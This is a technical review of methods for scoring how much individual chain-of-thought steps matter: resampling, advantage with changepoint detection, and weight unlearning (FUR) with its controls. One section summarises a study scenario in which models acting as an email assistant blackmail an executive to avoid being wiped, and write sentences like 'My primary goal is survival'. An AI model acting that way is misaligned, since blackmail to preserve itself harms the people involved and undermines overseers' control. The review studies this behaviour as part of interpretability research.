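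GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types to show which kinds mattered. Sentences that carry out calculations scored highest under forced answers. Under counterfactual importance, the highest-scoring sentences were those that make plans or manage uncertainty, for example by expressing doubt or going back on an earlier idea, while calculations and recalled facts scored lower. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same problems.

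Sentence 13 helps explain the difference. In the real rollouts, accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an answer there did not reveal the rise, because the model had chosen a method but had not yet done the conversion. Once the model has committed to a method, it usually completes the calculations in any rollout, so resampling gives the calculation sentences little credit.

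This is evidence that plans steer a chain, but it comes from ten problems chosen for their mixed results. Resampling also measures a sentence's total effect, including the effect of everything the model writes because of it. We therefore can't tell from a high score for sentence 13 which later sentences carried its effect to the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes resampling as less local than methods that link one piece of text directly to another. Bogdan and colleagues used the model's attention patterns to look for such links.

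### When the model returns to an idea

A model that skips an idea in one sentence may write it later. The replacement sentence would then pass the similarity filter even though the idea was still in the chain. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Thought Branches* by resampling again from any point where something similar to the original sentence reappears. They call the number of rounds it takes for the idea to stop reappearing "resilience". They also calculate a stricter importance score using only rollouts in which nothing similar appears in the rest of the chain.

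Macar and colleagues' main example is a scenario in which a model works as an email assistant at a company. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and their chains often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader might well take such a sentence as the reason for the blackmail. They took 20 blackmail chains from each of four reasoning models and drew 100 rollouts per sentence.

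All types of sentence had roughly similar scores under the ordinary counterfactual measure. Under the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out, while those about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. The self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds. So the models would probably have made the threat without stating this motive, although Macar and colleagues caution that the result cannot settle whether self-preservation plays a part inside the model.

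The stricter score also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the step. A chain that never returns to the idea of using the affair has probably followed a different line of reasoning, so some of the effect credited to one planning sentence may come from that whole line of reasoning.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether unnatural edits give misleading results. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into the chains. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in another context. A fourth group came from resampling at the point of insertion and keeping a sentence with the intended meaning. The table gives the share of insertions after which the model continued as if the sentence were not there.

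| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the first two scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences less often than the other insertions. Resampled sentences also changed the final decision much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely, while the other insertions had almost no effect. In mathematics, however, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The case for resampling over editing is therefore strong for open-ended decisions but weaker for mathematics problems, which researchers have used for most of their step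 scoring.

### Advantage

The KL divergence is never negative, so it does not show whether a step moved the model towards its predicted answer or away from it. It also responds to changes among the other answers. If a step leaves the predicted answer at 50% but moves a second answer from 40% to 10% and a third from 10% to 40%, the divergence is about 0.42.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this objection and propose a simpler measure, borrowed from reinforcement learning. Let s be the question and all the steps so far, and let a be the next step. They define:

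V(s) = the chance of reaching the chosen answer when the model continues from s

Q(s, a) = the same chance when the model continues from s with step a added

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value before the step, Q is the value after it, and A is the step's advantage. The chosen answer can be either the correct answer or the model's original answer, and Du and colleagues call the advantage for the original answer self-advantage. The two advantages are the same when the chain ended correctly, but they can have opposite signs when it ended wrongly. For example, a false step might raise the chance of the model's wrong answer from 0.3 to 0.9 and lower the chance of the right one from 0.6 to 0.1, which gives a self-advantage of 0.6 and an advantage for correctness of −0.5. Self-advantage is the relevant measure of what supported the predicted answer.

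The value after one step is also the value before the next, so the advantages in a chain add up to its final value minus its starting value. For self-advantage, the final value is close to 1 once the model has stated its answer. If the model was already 95% likely to reach that answer before writing anything, the steps' advantages add up to only about 0.05. Individual steps can still have large advantages if they cancel out.

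Macar and colleagues used the same signed difference in a study of hiring decisions, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time, but including it hardly changed the chance of a refusal, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. For one résumé, "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of a yes by 4.9 percentage points. That sentence restates that the decision is only about an interview, without adding any facts about the candidate. Step 3 of the refraction chain would probably score low for the same reason as "Therefore, the answer is no".

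### Sampling error

Researchers can only estimate V and Q by counting rollouts, and the errors are large compared with the effects. Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts at each step and wanted to find steps whose advantage was greater than 0.1 in either direction. When the true probability is near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two estimates is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = √0.01 = 0.1

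The typical error is as large as the threshold. A step with no effect would appear to have an advantage of at least 0.1 about a third of the time, and chains in this study often had dozens or hundreds of steps. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing neighbouring steps one pair at a time would reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. To reliably detect a difference of 0.1 this way, they would have needed about 392 rollouts at each step.

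They used changepoint detection instead. It assumes that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which lets them pool the rollouts from each stretch. With 1,250 rollouts in a stretch of 25 steps, the standard error of the difference between two such stretches is about 0.02, small enough to detect a change of 0.1.

An algorithm divides each chain into level stretches, with a penalty for each jump between them. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that the algorithm would find a jump in at most 2% of simulated chains that had none. They then kept a jump only if it had at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 and the data placed it at a single step. They call the steps at these jumps consequential. For self-advantage, 7,563 of 17,310 candidate jumps passed.

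To check the result, they split the rollouts in half, picked consequential steps using one half, and tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% held up, compared with 10% to 36% of the steps picked by comparing neighbouring steps. This is good evidence that the labels are stable. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) compares neighbouring tokens, using 64 rollouts at each position, to find sudden drops in the chance of a correct answer. Its threshold adapts to the data. Removing the tokens it identifies can restore the model's performance, which is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the original estimates.

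In simulations, changepoint detection found a jump of 0.3 about 96% of the time but a jump of 0.15 only about half the time. When the value rose gradually over five steps, the method usually attributed the change to just one of them. Du and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of the chains from their thinking model, which writes long reasoning before it responds, may contain gradual changes. A step labeled consequential is therefore one with a large, sudden and lasting effect, and a step without the label may still have a smaller effect.

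Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 rollouts per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* gives the amount of computation as a reason for trying to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations.

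### How often a step changes the outcome

Du and colleagues collected 1,800 responses from each of three Qwen3 models to mathematics questions ranging from school to competition level, and treated each block of text between blank lines as a step. For the smallest model, with thinking mode off, about 2% of steps were consequential for its own answer. With thinking mode on, the chains were much longer, but the figure was about 0.5%, or one or two steps in a chain of 300.

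It can be hard to guess which steps change the chance of reaching the final answer. Early in one geometry problem, the model checked for "an error in the problem setup", which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Much later, it checked whether "my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led it to use a wrong sign in the position of one point, and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues found that other language models were poor at identifying such steps from the text, especially in correct solutions.

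The types of step that mattered agree only partly with the *Thought Anchors* results. With thinking mode off, steps that managed uncertainty (by expressing doubt or backtracking) or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential in correct responses. With thinking mode on, steps that managed uncertainty and calculations ranked highest. In *Thought Anchors*, calculations and self-checks had relatively little effect, so only steps that managed uncertainty ranked high in both studies. The models and the definitions of importance differ, so a general ranking of step types does not seem justified yet.

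Harder questions had more responses with at least one consequential step, as one would expect if the model starts with less idea of the answer. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues found similarly uneven progress in six other models. They tracked the chance of a correct answer on competition problems, using 128 rollouts per position. Depending on the model, this chance rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of the chains that ended correctly. Many of the others contained tangents, in which the model pursued an unpromising approach and its chance of a correct answer fell, sometimes sharply, before recovering.

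### What a planted cue does to the steps

Du and colleagues also measured advantage in a standard faithfulness test, which adds a cue to the question to see whether the model follows it. They chose 100 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B judged each post with thinking mode on. One version of the prompt added a sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong.

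The model sided with the author in 37 cases without the cue and in 95 with it. With the cue, the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the share of steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. The chains were only slightly shorter, falling from about 19 steps to about 16. In the example the researchers show, the chance of the final answer was close to 100% throughout the chain with the cue, so no step could raise it much.

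The drop appeared both when the cue changed the model's answer and in the 37 cases where the model had agreed with the author anyway. So the cue seems to have fixed the answer in advance even when the model would have given the same answer without it. The experiment used a small model and a single cue that always pointed the same way, but the difference is far too large to be sampling error.

Reasoning written under a cue can influence the answer. In a related experiment, Macar and colleagues found 40 exam questions where a hint made a 14-billion-parameter model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They added this chain one sentence at a time to a prompt without the hint, and drew 100 rollouts after each addition. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single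 sentence responsible for most of the increase.

The two results are compatible. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could determine the answer on its own. Macar and colleagues removed the cue, so any remaining influence had to come from the reasoning text. A slanted sentence could therefore have zero advantage in the first setting and still push the model towards the hinted answer in the second. This is another case of overdetermination, in which the prompt and the reasoning are each enough to produce the answer. A method that looks for sudden jumps is also bad at finding an influence that builds up over a whole chain.

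### Necessary steps with no advantage

One objection to advantage is that a step can be essential to the argument and still score zero. Suppose a problem requires the model to multiply 17 by 24, and it always gets the right answer when it writes out the working. The table uses invented probabilities for the step that states the product.

| Test | p(predicted answer) before the step | p(predicted answer) after the step | Difference |
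|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (advantage) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Forced answer | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the step makes no difference because the model would do the multiplication anyway. In the second row, the model has to answer without doing it, and usually fails. Bachmann and colleagues likewise note about their measure that a model may be able to do a long multiplication reliably and still need to write it down.

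Du and colleagues accept that this happens, and give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in the chain. They argue that zero is the right score because such a step carries no new information about which answer the model will reach. This is a fair defence of advantage as a measure of turning points. But advantage cannot distinguish a redundant step from a necessary one that the model always writes, and that difference matters when judging whether a step supports the answer.

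Comparing the step only with its alternatives sounds like a solution. Du and colleagues prove that the resulting score is the ordinary advantage divided by the chance of writing a different step:

A(s, a) compared with other steps = A(s, a) / (1 − probability of writing a)

If the model writes a step 95% of the time and the step's advantage is 0.02, the corrected score is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. But only about 5 in 100 rollouts would contain an alternative, so the estimate would be very noisy, and the formula is undefined for a step the model always writes. Deciding what counts as a different step also raises the same problem as the similarity filter. Du and colleagues did not try this version on real chains. Even a perfect estimate could be zero, because a model that skips the multiplication in one step may do it in the next.

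The objection also affects how to interpret another of their findings. When they turned on thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from every point in the chain rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But these values come from rollouts in which the model still reasons at length. A high starting value shows that the model will reliably reach the answer if it is allowed to write out its reasoning, which it may still need to do. Only having the model answer directly would show whether it had the solution from the start.

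A large advantage can also be misleading. Bachmann and colleagues found that in some chains the chance of a correct answer stayed near zero and rose sharply only at the very end. These answers were nearly always lucky guesses, and sometimes the model wrote that it was guessing. For one small Qwen model, this happened in 20% of the correct chains they analysed. Du and colleagues found something similar in wrong responses, where steps that announced the answer were consequential more often than any other type of step. The announcement gets a high score because no earlier step had favoured that answer.

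## Unlearning a step from the model's weights

Editing and resampling change the text a model works from but not its weights, so the model may still use the definition of "refract" from its weights when the chain lacks step 1. Tutek and colleagues argue that ruling this out requires measuring what the weights contribute, which means changing them. Inserting a mistake doesn't solve the problem, because a model may follow false text even when its weights hold the right information.

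FUR is one version of a general framework with two stages. In the first stage, the researcher changes the model's weights, using one reasoning step as a guide, and checks that the change removed the intended content without damaging much else. FUR makes this change by unlearning. In the second stage, the researcher compares the model's behaviour before and after the change.

### From a sentence to training examples

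Tutek and colleagues use the content words in each sentence of the chain and skip sentences with too few of them. Most of the skipped items are list numbers such as "1." that the software wrongly splits off as sentences.

Each content word becomes one training example. The input is the text before the word, and the output is the word the model should become less likely to write. From "Refract means to bend light", one example makes "bend" less likely after "Refract means to", and another makes "light" less likely after "Refract means to bend". In early trials, training against every word, including ones like "to", damaged the model's fluency.

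These examples form the forget set. Tutek and colleagues also build a retain set from four randomly chosen steps in chains for other questions, and they train the model to keep its predictions on these steps unchanged.

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. Earlier research had found that the second matrix acts as a store of facts. FUR trains only this second matrix in each layer and freezes all other weights. It makes five passes over the forget set, updating the weights once per pass. The researchers restart from the original model for each reasoning step, so a chain of seven steps produces seven altered models.

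They also considered ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing individual facts in a model's weights. Both need the facts in a fixed format, which free-text reasoning doesn't have, and both performed poorly on paraphrases.

### Negative preference optimisation

The obvious way to make a model forget a sentence is to run ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the log probability of a text. Gradient ascent, so called because it climbs the error that training usually descends, lowers it by minimising

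L_GA = average of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes word y after context x. A logarithm has no lower limit, so this loss can keep falling for ever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that models trained this way soon collapse, losing their general abilities and writing gibberish.

Their alternative adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse responses. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the worse one, which here is the word to forget:

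L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log [1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β]

Here π₀ is the original, frozen model, and β is a setting, which FUR fixes at 0.1. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient, the direction and size of the push on the weights, is the gradient-ascent push for each example multiplied by

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

W equals 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the word becomes less likely. In a simple classification setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance between the weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

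FUR adds a penalty for changes to the retain set. It is the average KL divergence, the measure *Thought Anchors* used to compare answers, between the next-word predictions of the altered and original models:

L = L_NPO + average of D(π ‖ π₀) over the retain set

With FUR's settings, NPO does little to slow the unlearning. When a word's probability has halved, W is still 0.97, and even when it has fallen to a thousandth of its original value, W is 0.67. The first of FUR's five updates is plain gradient ascent, because W is exactly 1 and the KL penalty is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. The small number of updates and the learning rate, which sets the size of each one, are probably what limit the damage.

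*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in larger unlearning runs. Most values of W stayed close to 1 throughout the first pass, and the model's general performance dropped early. The paper also reports that NPO works better on some material than on other material. It measures forgetting on TOFU, a test set about 200 invented authors, with a score where 1 is the best possible match with a model that never saw the data. NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half, and it did badly on text the model had memorised strongly.

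This could matter for FUR, whose targets are single words and often common knowledge. The definition of "refract", for example, probably appears many times in a model's training data. But Fan and colleagues unlearned many examples together, and much of the trouble arose because easy examples took up unlearning effort that the hard ones needed. FUR unlearns one step at a time, so the imbalance would be between words in the same step.

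### Efficacy and specificity

With TOFU, researchers can compare the unlearned model to a second model trained without the data about the invented authors. Tutek and colleagues rely on indirect checks because nobody can retrain LLaMA-3 without everything it read about refraction.

Efficacy is the share of a step's probability that unlearning removes. For a step r with T tokens, they define

P(r) = (1/T) × p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

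efficacy = [P(r) before − P(r) after] / P(r) before

where each token's probability depends on the question, the earlier steps and the earlier tokens. They call P(r) length-normalised, but dividing a product by T does not correct for length. The usual correction is the geometric mean, which takes the T-th root of the product. In the efficacy ratio the two factors of 1/T cancel, so the printed formula compares the raw probabilities of the whole sentence.

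The difference can be large. Suppose step 1 has seven tokens, and unlearning lowers the probability of each from 0.8 to 0.7. Efficacy is 12.5% with the geometric mean but 61% with the printed formula, and the second figure would be higher for a longer sentence. The formula may be a misprint, but an efficacy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version the code uses.

Tutek and colleagues want the model to become less likely to use the step in its reasoning but still able to write the sentence, so they don't aim for an efficacy of 100%. A model that could never write it would probably have lost some fluency too. Efficacy is measured on the same sentence used in training, so it shows that the model has become less likely to write that sentence, but not that it no longer knows the fact.

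Specificity measures side effects. The researchers set aside 20 questions from the same dataset and count how many direct answers stay the same after unlearning:

specificity = unchanged direct answers / 20

For each model and dataset, the researchers considered learning rates that kept average specificity at about 95%, meaning that about one answer in 20 changed. They chose the one with the highest efficacy. As a broader check, they unlearned every step in ten chains and tested the altered models on the MMLU exam questions. Accuracy hardly changed.

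### FF-hard and FF-soft

The scores come from the direct answers. Let y be the original direct answer, and let p(y) be its probability among the options. Then

FF-soft for a step = p(y) before unlearning the step − p(y) after unlearning it

FF-hard for a chain = 1 if unlearning any one step changes the top answer, and 0 otherwise

The table applies both to the refraction question, with invented probabilities.

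| Step unlearned | p(eyeglasses) | p(mirrors) | Direct answer | FF-soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 | Eyeglasses | |
| Step 1 (definition) | 0.40 | 0.55 | Mirrors | 0.40 |
| Step 2 (question) | 0.86 | 0.10 | Eyeglasses | −0.06 |
| Step 3 (conclusion) | 0.25 | 0.65 | Mirrors | 0.55 |

FF-hard is 1 here, and it would still be 1 if only step 3 had changed the answer. The FF-soft scores add up to 0.89, which is more than the original 0.80 probability of "eyeglasses". Unlike advantages, FF-soft scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, because each comes from a separate copy of the original model. They can be used to rank steps, but they aren't shares of the credit for the answer.

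Tutek and colleagues give FF-soft a range of 0 to 1, but the formula allows values from −1 to 1, and their results include negative scores. In one chain they show, unlearning a sentence of background information raised the probability of the model's answer. When they chose steps for people to rate, they put steps whose unlearning raised that probability by at least 0.25 in a separate group. A negative score could mean that the step's content counted against the answer, or that the disturbance to the weights happened to make the answer more probable.

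### Which questions qualify

FUR applies only to questions where the model gives the same answer directly as it does after a chain. Suppose the model had answered mirrors directly and eyeglasses after reasoning. The chain would support eyeglasses, but FUR monitors the direct answer, which would come from whatever led the model to mirrors. A change in that answer would therefore not be evidence about the chain.

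The rule selects the questions on which the reasoning text is least necessary. Removing an eligible chain entirely leaves the answer unchanged by definition, so the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues would class the chain as post-hoc. Tutek and colleagues object to discarding post-hoc chains, which can still be faithful, and use FUR to test them.

Two other tests were run on the same questions. Paraphrasing flagged only about 3% of chains as unfaithful, but chains it didn't flag may still be unfaithful. CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that influence an answer with those that influence its explanation, gave an undefined score in 90% of cases.

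### How often the answer changed

Tutek and colleagues tested LLaMA-3 models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters (LLaMA-8B and LLaMA-3B below), the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-2, and Phi-3. Their November 2025 version covers five datasets: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, a set of questions about sports, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether George Washington's speeches could have been recorded live to a compact disc. An earlier version did not include TruthfulQA.

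The table shows the share of eligible chains in which unlearning any step changed the direct answer, then the share in which inserting a mistake into any step changed the answer given after the chain. The figures come from the four-dataset version.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 40% / 16% | 44% / 18% | 29% / 30% | 31% / 32% |
| LLaMA-3B | 64% / 31% | 69% / 46% | 65% / 65% | 71% / 48% |
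| Mistral-2 | 40% / 32% | 60% / 36% | 45% / 37% | 48% / 30% |
| Phi-3 | 39% / 28% | 46% / 38% | 54% / 52% | 22% / 50% |

Unlearning changed more answers than mistakes did in 12 of the 16 comparisons, with an average of 48% of answers changed against 37%. For LLaMA-3B on ARC-Challenge, the figures are 64.4% and 31.1%, or 114 and 55 of the 177 eligible questions. Some of the other gaps are tiny, such as on Sports, where the two methods differ by a single question for each LLaMA model.

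For TruthfulQA, the later version gives results from the 30 questions used to choose the learning rate. At the rate the selection rule picks, unlearning changed the answer to 47% of questions for Phi-3, 60% for LLaMA-8B, 63% for Mistral-2 and 83% for LLaMA-3B. These are rough estimates because the samples are small.

Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests of contextual faithfulness may underestimate how faithful chains are. That is plausible, but the comparison favours FUR in at least two ways. First, the eligibility rule keeps only questions the model can answer without the text. Second, in their mistake test, Tutek and colleagues replaced one sentence and kept the rest of the original chain, whereas Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake.

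One of their examples shows why this matters. The question is whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and LLaMA-8B wrote that being a skilled rapper doesn't necessarily make him good at mathematics. In the false version of this step, he is a talented mathematician who isn't necessarily good at rapping. The sentences after it were unchanged, including one stating that clever rhymes about numbers are not the same as solving complex problems. The altered chain still supported "no" almost as strongly as before.

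The results on Sports may be too low for a different reason. Its questions rely on much of the same knowledge, so even precise unlearning can change the answers to some of the 20 held-out questions. This reduces specificity, so the selection rule results in a lower learning rate. Unlearning is then weaker and changes fewer answers, which lowers the score.

### Individual steps

Unlearning a single step changed the answer less often. On the four datasets for which Tutek and colleagues report this rate, it ranged from 8% of Phi-3's steps on StrategyQA to 32% of Mistral-2's on OpenBookQA. Most steps therefore have no visible effect on the direct answer, even when the chain as a whole counts as faithful.

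FF-hard also depends on how many steps a chain has, because each step is another chance for unlearning to change the answer. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning a single step changed the answer at similar rates for the two models, 20% of steps for LLaMA-8B and 24% for LLaMA-3B. But LLaMA-8B's chains averaged about four sentences and LLaMA-3B's about seven, and their chain-level FF-hard scores were 40% and 64%. Much of the apparent difference in faithfulness between these models may therefore come from chain length.

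The steps whose unlearning changes the answer also seem to be concentrated in certain chains. For LLaMA-3B, 24% of steps have this effect, and with about seven steps per chain, that averages about 1.7 per chain. About 36% of the chains have no such steps, so the others must average about 2.7. Those chains may contain several essential steps. The model may also have been close to undecided on some questions, so that almost any unlearning would have changed its answer.

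### What the model writes afterwards

In a second comparison, Tutek and colleagues let the altered model reason before it answers, to check whether unlearning has changed more than its choice of letter. In an OpenBookQA example from LLaMA-8B, the first update moved all the probability from the original answer to two other options, and the model's new chain contained arguments against its earlier answer. Later updates changed the chain very little. The first update is plain gradient ascent, so the features that distinguish NPO from gradient ascent played no part in the initial switch.

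To measure this more widely, Tutek and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the chains from before and after unlearning and asked whether both supported the same option. In the four-dataset results, the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini judged that the new chain supported a different answer ranged from 67% for LLaMA-8B to 94% for LLaMA-3B, both on StrategyQA. They take this as confirmation that the unlearned steps had been part of the model's reasoning.

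These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers included a case only if the altered model gave the same new answer both directly and after a chain. A chain normally argues for the answer that follows it, so the reasoning in these cases was likely to change too. The percentages show that, in most of the selected cases, the model argued for its new answer and did not simply attach a different letter to the old argument, but they don't measure how often unlearning changes the model's reasoning in general.

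### Why the score is a lower bound

When unlearning individual steps never changes the answer, Tutek and colleagues see three possible explanations: the unlearning failed to remove the knowledge, the model had another valid route to the same answer, or the chain was unfaithful. They can't distinguish these cases with FUR, so they describe FF-hard as a lower bound on how often a model's reasoning is faithful.

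Phi-3's score of 22% on StrategyQA may be low because the unlearning failed. On the 30 trial questions, the selected learning rate reduced the probability of Phi-3's steps by only about 14%, compared with 59% for Mistral-2. The low score is therefore poor evidence that Phi-3's chains are unfaithful.

The second explanation is again overdetermination, this time within the weights. Unlearning several steps together could test this, but it would also disturb the model more.

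The formula obscures this asymmetry because it gives a 0 to every chain whose answer doesn't change. Zaman and Srivastava restate the method as counting a step as faithful "if and only if" the direct answer changes when the model unlearns it. Under that definition, a step counts as unfaithful if the answer stays the same because unlearning failed. It seems better to treat a 1 as evidence of faithfulness and a 0 as inconclusive.

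A lower bound also requires correct positive results, and some may be wrong. For LLaMA-3B on ARC-Challenge, specificity on the trial questions was 97.4%, so unlearning a step changed 2.6% of the answers to other questions. If each step independently had the same 2.6% chance of changing the answer to the tested question, about 17% of seven-step chains would count as faithful by accident. Accidents at that rate would explain only part of the 64% score. But the tested question is much closer to the unlearned text than a random question is, so its answer may be easier to change. Mitsuhashi and colleagues changed the refraction answer with a sentence about decomposition, so such accidents can happen.

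### A lighter version, and the cost

In the later version of the paper, Tutek and colleagues also try LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of training that uses fewer resources because it freezes the original matrix and learns a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. They used ranks of 8, 32 and 128 on the two LLaMA models, with 30 questions each from Sports and StrategyQA.

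LoRA's FF-hard scores were comparable to those from training the full matrix. When LLaMA-3B changed its answer, the judge found that the new chain supported a different option in 80% to 90% of cases. Some settings left fewer than five usable questions, so the experiment is closer to a feasibility test than a second set of results. LoRA disturbed the models less and allowed much higher learning rates. Tutek and colleagues consider it a viable substitute, but think completely removing the information still requires training the full matrix.

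FUR requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models. It also takes more computing than editing the reasoning text. Unlearning every step in one dataset took about two and a half hours on average, using one 49-gigabyte graphics card for the smaller models and two for the larger ones. Including all the checks and the new chains, a dataset took 16 to 20 hours. Generating the inserted mistakes took 20 to 40 minutes per dataset and model, and cost about $5 in total.

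The chains were also short, averaging from 3.7 sentences for Mistral-2 on ARC-Challenge to 10.2 for Phi-3 on TruthfulQA. The earlier version gives averages of 6.2 to 8.5 sentences, depending on the dataset, but these probably don't describe all four models, since they nearly match the later figures for Phi-3 alone.

Computing time alone wouldn't rule out using FUR on longer chains. Two and a half hours per dataset is roughly six seconds per step, so the 144-sentence mathematics chains in *Thought Anchors* would take about a quarter of an hour each, not counting any checks. The eligibility rule is a bigger obstacle. On hard mathematics problems, a model often can't reach the same answer without writing out its reasoning, so FUR has no suitable direct answer to monitor. Tutek and colleagues also chose questions in ordinary language because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. A model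 can lose the definition of "refract" and keep most of its other abilities, but it is much less clear what unlearning one multiplication would mean.

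## How much of the effect comes from unlearning itself

In FUR, a changed answer counts as evidence that the model used the unlearned step. This inference is justified only if unlearning something else would not have changed the answer. Tutek and colleagues checked for side effects on other questions, but not on the tested question. Mitsuhashi and colleagues did so by repeating the procedure with sentences that should not affect the answer.

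### Unlearning a different sentence

Mitsuhashi and colleagues worried that the answer might change just because any training disturbs the weights. They also worried that unlearning might remove what the model associates with the individual words of a step, rather than the fact those words express.

They designed a control for each. In the irrelevant-step control, they replace the step with a sentence from elsewhere in the dataset, of similar length and with as few of the same content words as possible. For step 3 of the refraction chain, this was the sentence about things taking decades to decompose. In the word-shuffle control, they keep the words of the step but scramble their order, so that step 1 might become "Light means refract bend to." The model then unlearns the replacement just as it would have unlearned the real step, and the researchers subtract one score from the other:

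Δ = FF-hard with real steps − FF-hard with control sentences

They tested LLaMA-3 models of three sizes on four of the datasets that Tutek and colleagues used. Each cell below gives the percentages of chains in which the answer changed after unlearning real, irrelevant and shuffled steps, in that order.

| Question set | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 68.2 / 36.4 / 56.6 | 40.6 / 22.3 / 27.4 | 14.2 / 13.8 / 12.8 |
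| OpenBookQA | 69.6 / 41.7 / 51.8 | 43.1 / 23.9 / 28.9 | 25.0 / 17.8 / 16.0 |
| Sports | 63.1 / 62.5 / 50.0 | 26.9 / 17.0 / 19.3 | 26.8 / 22.2 / 23.2 |
| StrategyQA | 69.4 / 41.6 / 45.7 | 34.4 / 25.3 / 23.1 | 25.0 / 29.7 / 29.7 |
| Average | 67.6 / 45.6 / 51.0 | 36.3 / 22.1 / 24.7 | 22.8 / 20.9 / 20.4 |

For the 8B model, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed the answer about 60% as often as unlearning real steps did. On average, the rate for real steps was 14.2 percentage points higher than for irrelevant sentences and 11.6 points higher than for shuffled ones. Real steps had a clear extra effect on the two science sets, where the gap between them and irrelevant sentences was 18 to 19 points, but this gap was about half as large on Sports and StrategyQA.

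The oddest result is on Sports, where unlearning an irrelevant sentence changed the 3B model's answer almost exactly as often as unlearning a real step. The Sports questions overlap so much that a sentence from another question may not be irrelevant. The model was also right only 50% of the time when it answered these yes-or-no questions directly, so it may have been close to guessing, which would make its answers easy to change.

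At 70B, the average gap fell to about 2 points, and on StrategyQA unlearning the controls changed more answers than unlearning the real steps. Alternative reasoning paths in larger models might explain this, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues also reused the 8B model's learning rate without tuning it. That rate was high enough to disturb the answers, since unlearning irrelevant sentences changed nearly as many as at 8B, but it may still have been too low to remove facts that a larger model stores more securely. I would not conclude from these figures that the 70B model's chains are less faithful.

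### Why the controls change so many answers

The check on held-out questions underestimated this effect. For LLaMA-3B on ARC-Challenge, if unlearning accidentally changed answers only as often as it did on held-out questions, the answer would change in about 17% of seven-step chains. Unlearning irrelevant sentences changed it in 36%.

One likely reason is that FUR trains the model with the question and the earlier steps in its context. If the control keeps that context, as it seems to, even training on a sentence about decomposition changes how the model responds to text about refraction. The scores also count changes differently. Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe FF-hard as counting a change after any of the five training passes, while specificity is an average over the passes, including the early ones, which do less damage.

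Research on other uses of unlearning makes this explanation more plausible. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models and concluded that unlearning seems to work by disrupting the model's focus on keywords in the prompt. Much of the "forgotten" knowledge came back when the prompt emphasised those keywords, with no change to the weights. If FUR has the same effect, the refraction answer could change because the model focuses less on the word "refracts" in the question, even though the definition is still stored in its weights.

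Side effects also seem worse on topics close to the unlearned material. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after it unlearned material about Harry Potter. The altered model gave slightly vaguer and less accurate completions to prompts about other named entities, but almost nothing changed on two other kinds of prompt. Every held-out question is further from the unlearned text than the tested question is, so specificity probably understates the risk to the tested question.

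### What the subtraction can and cannot remove

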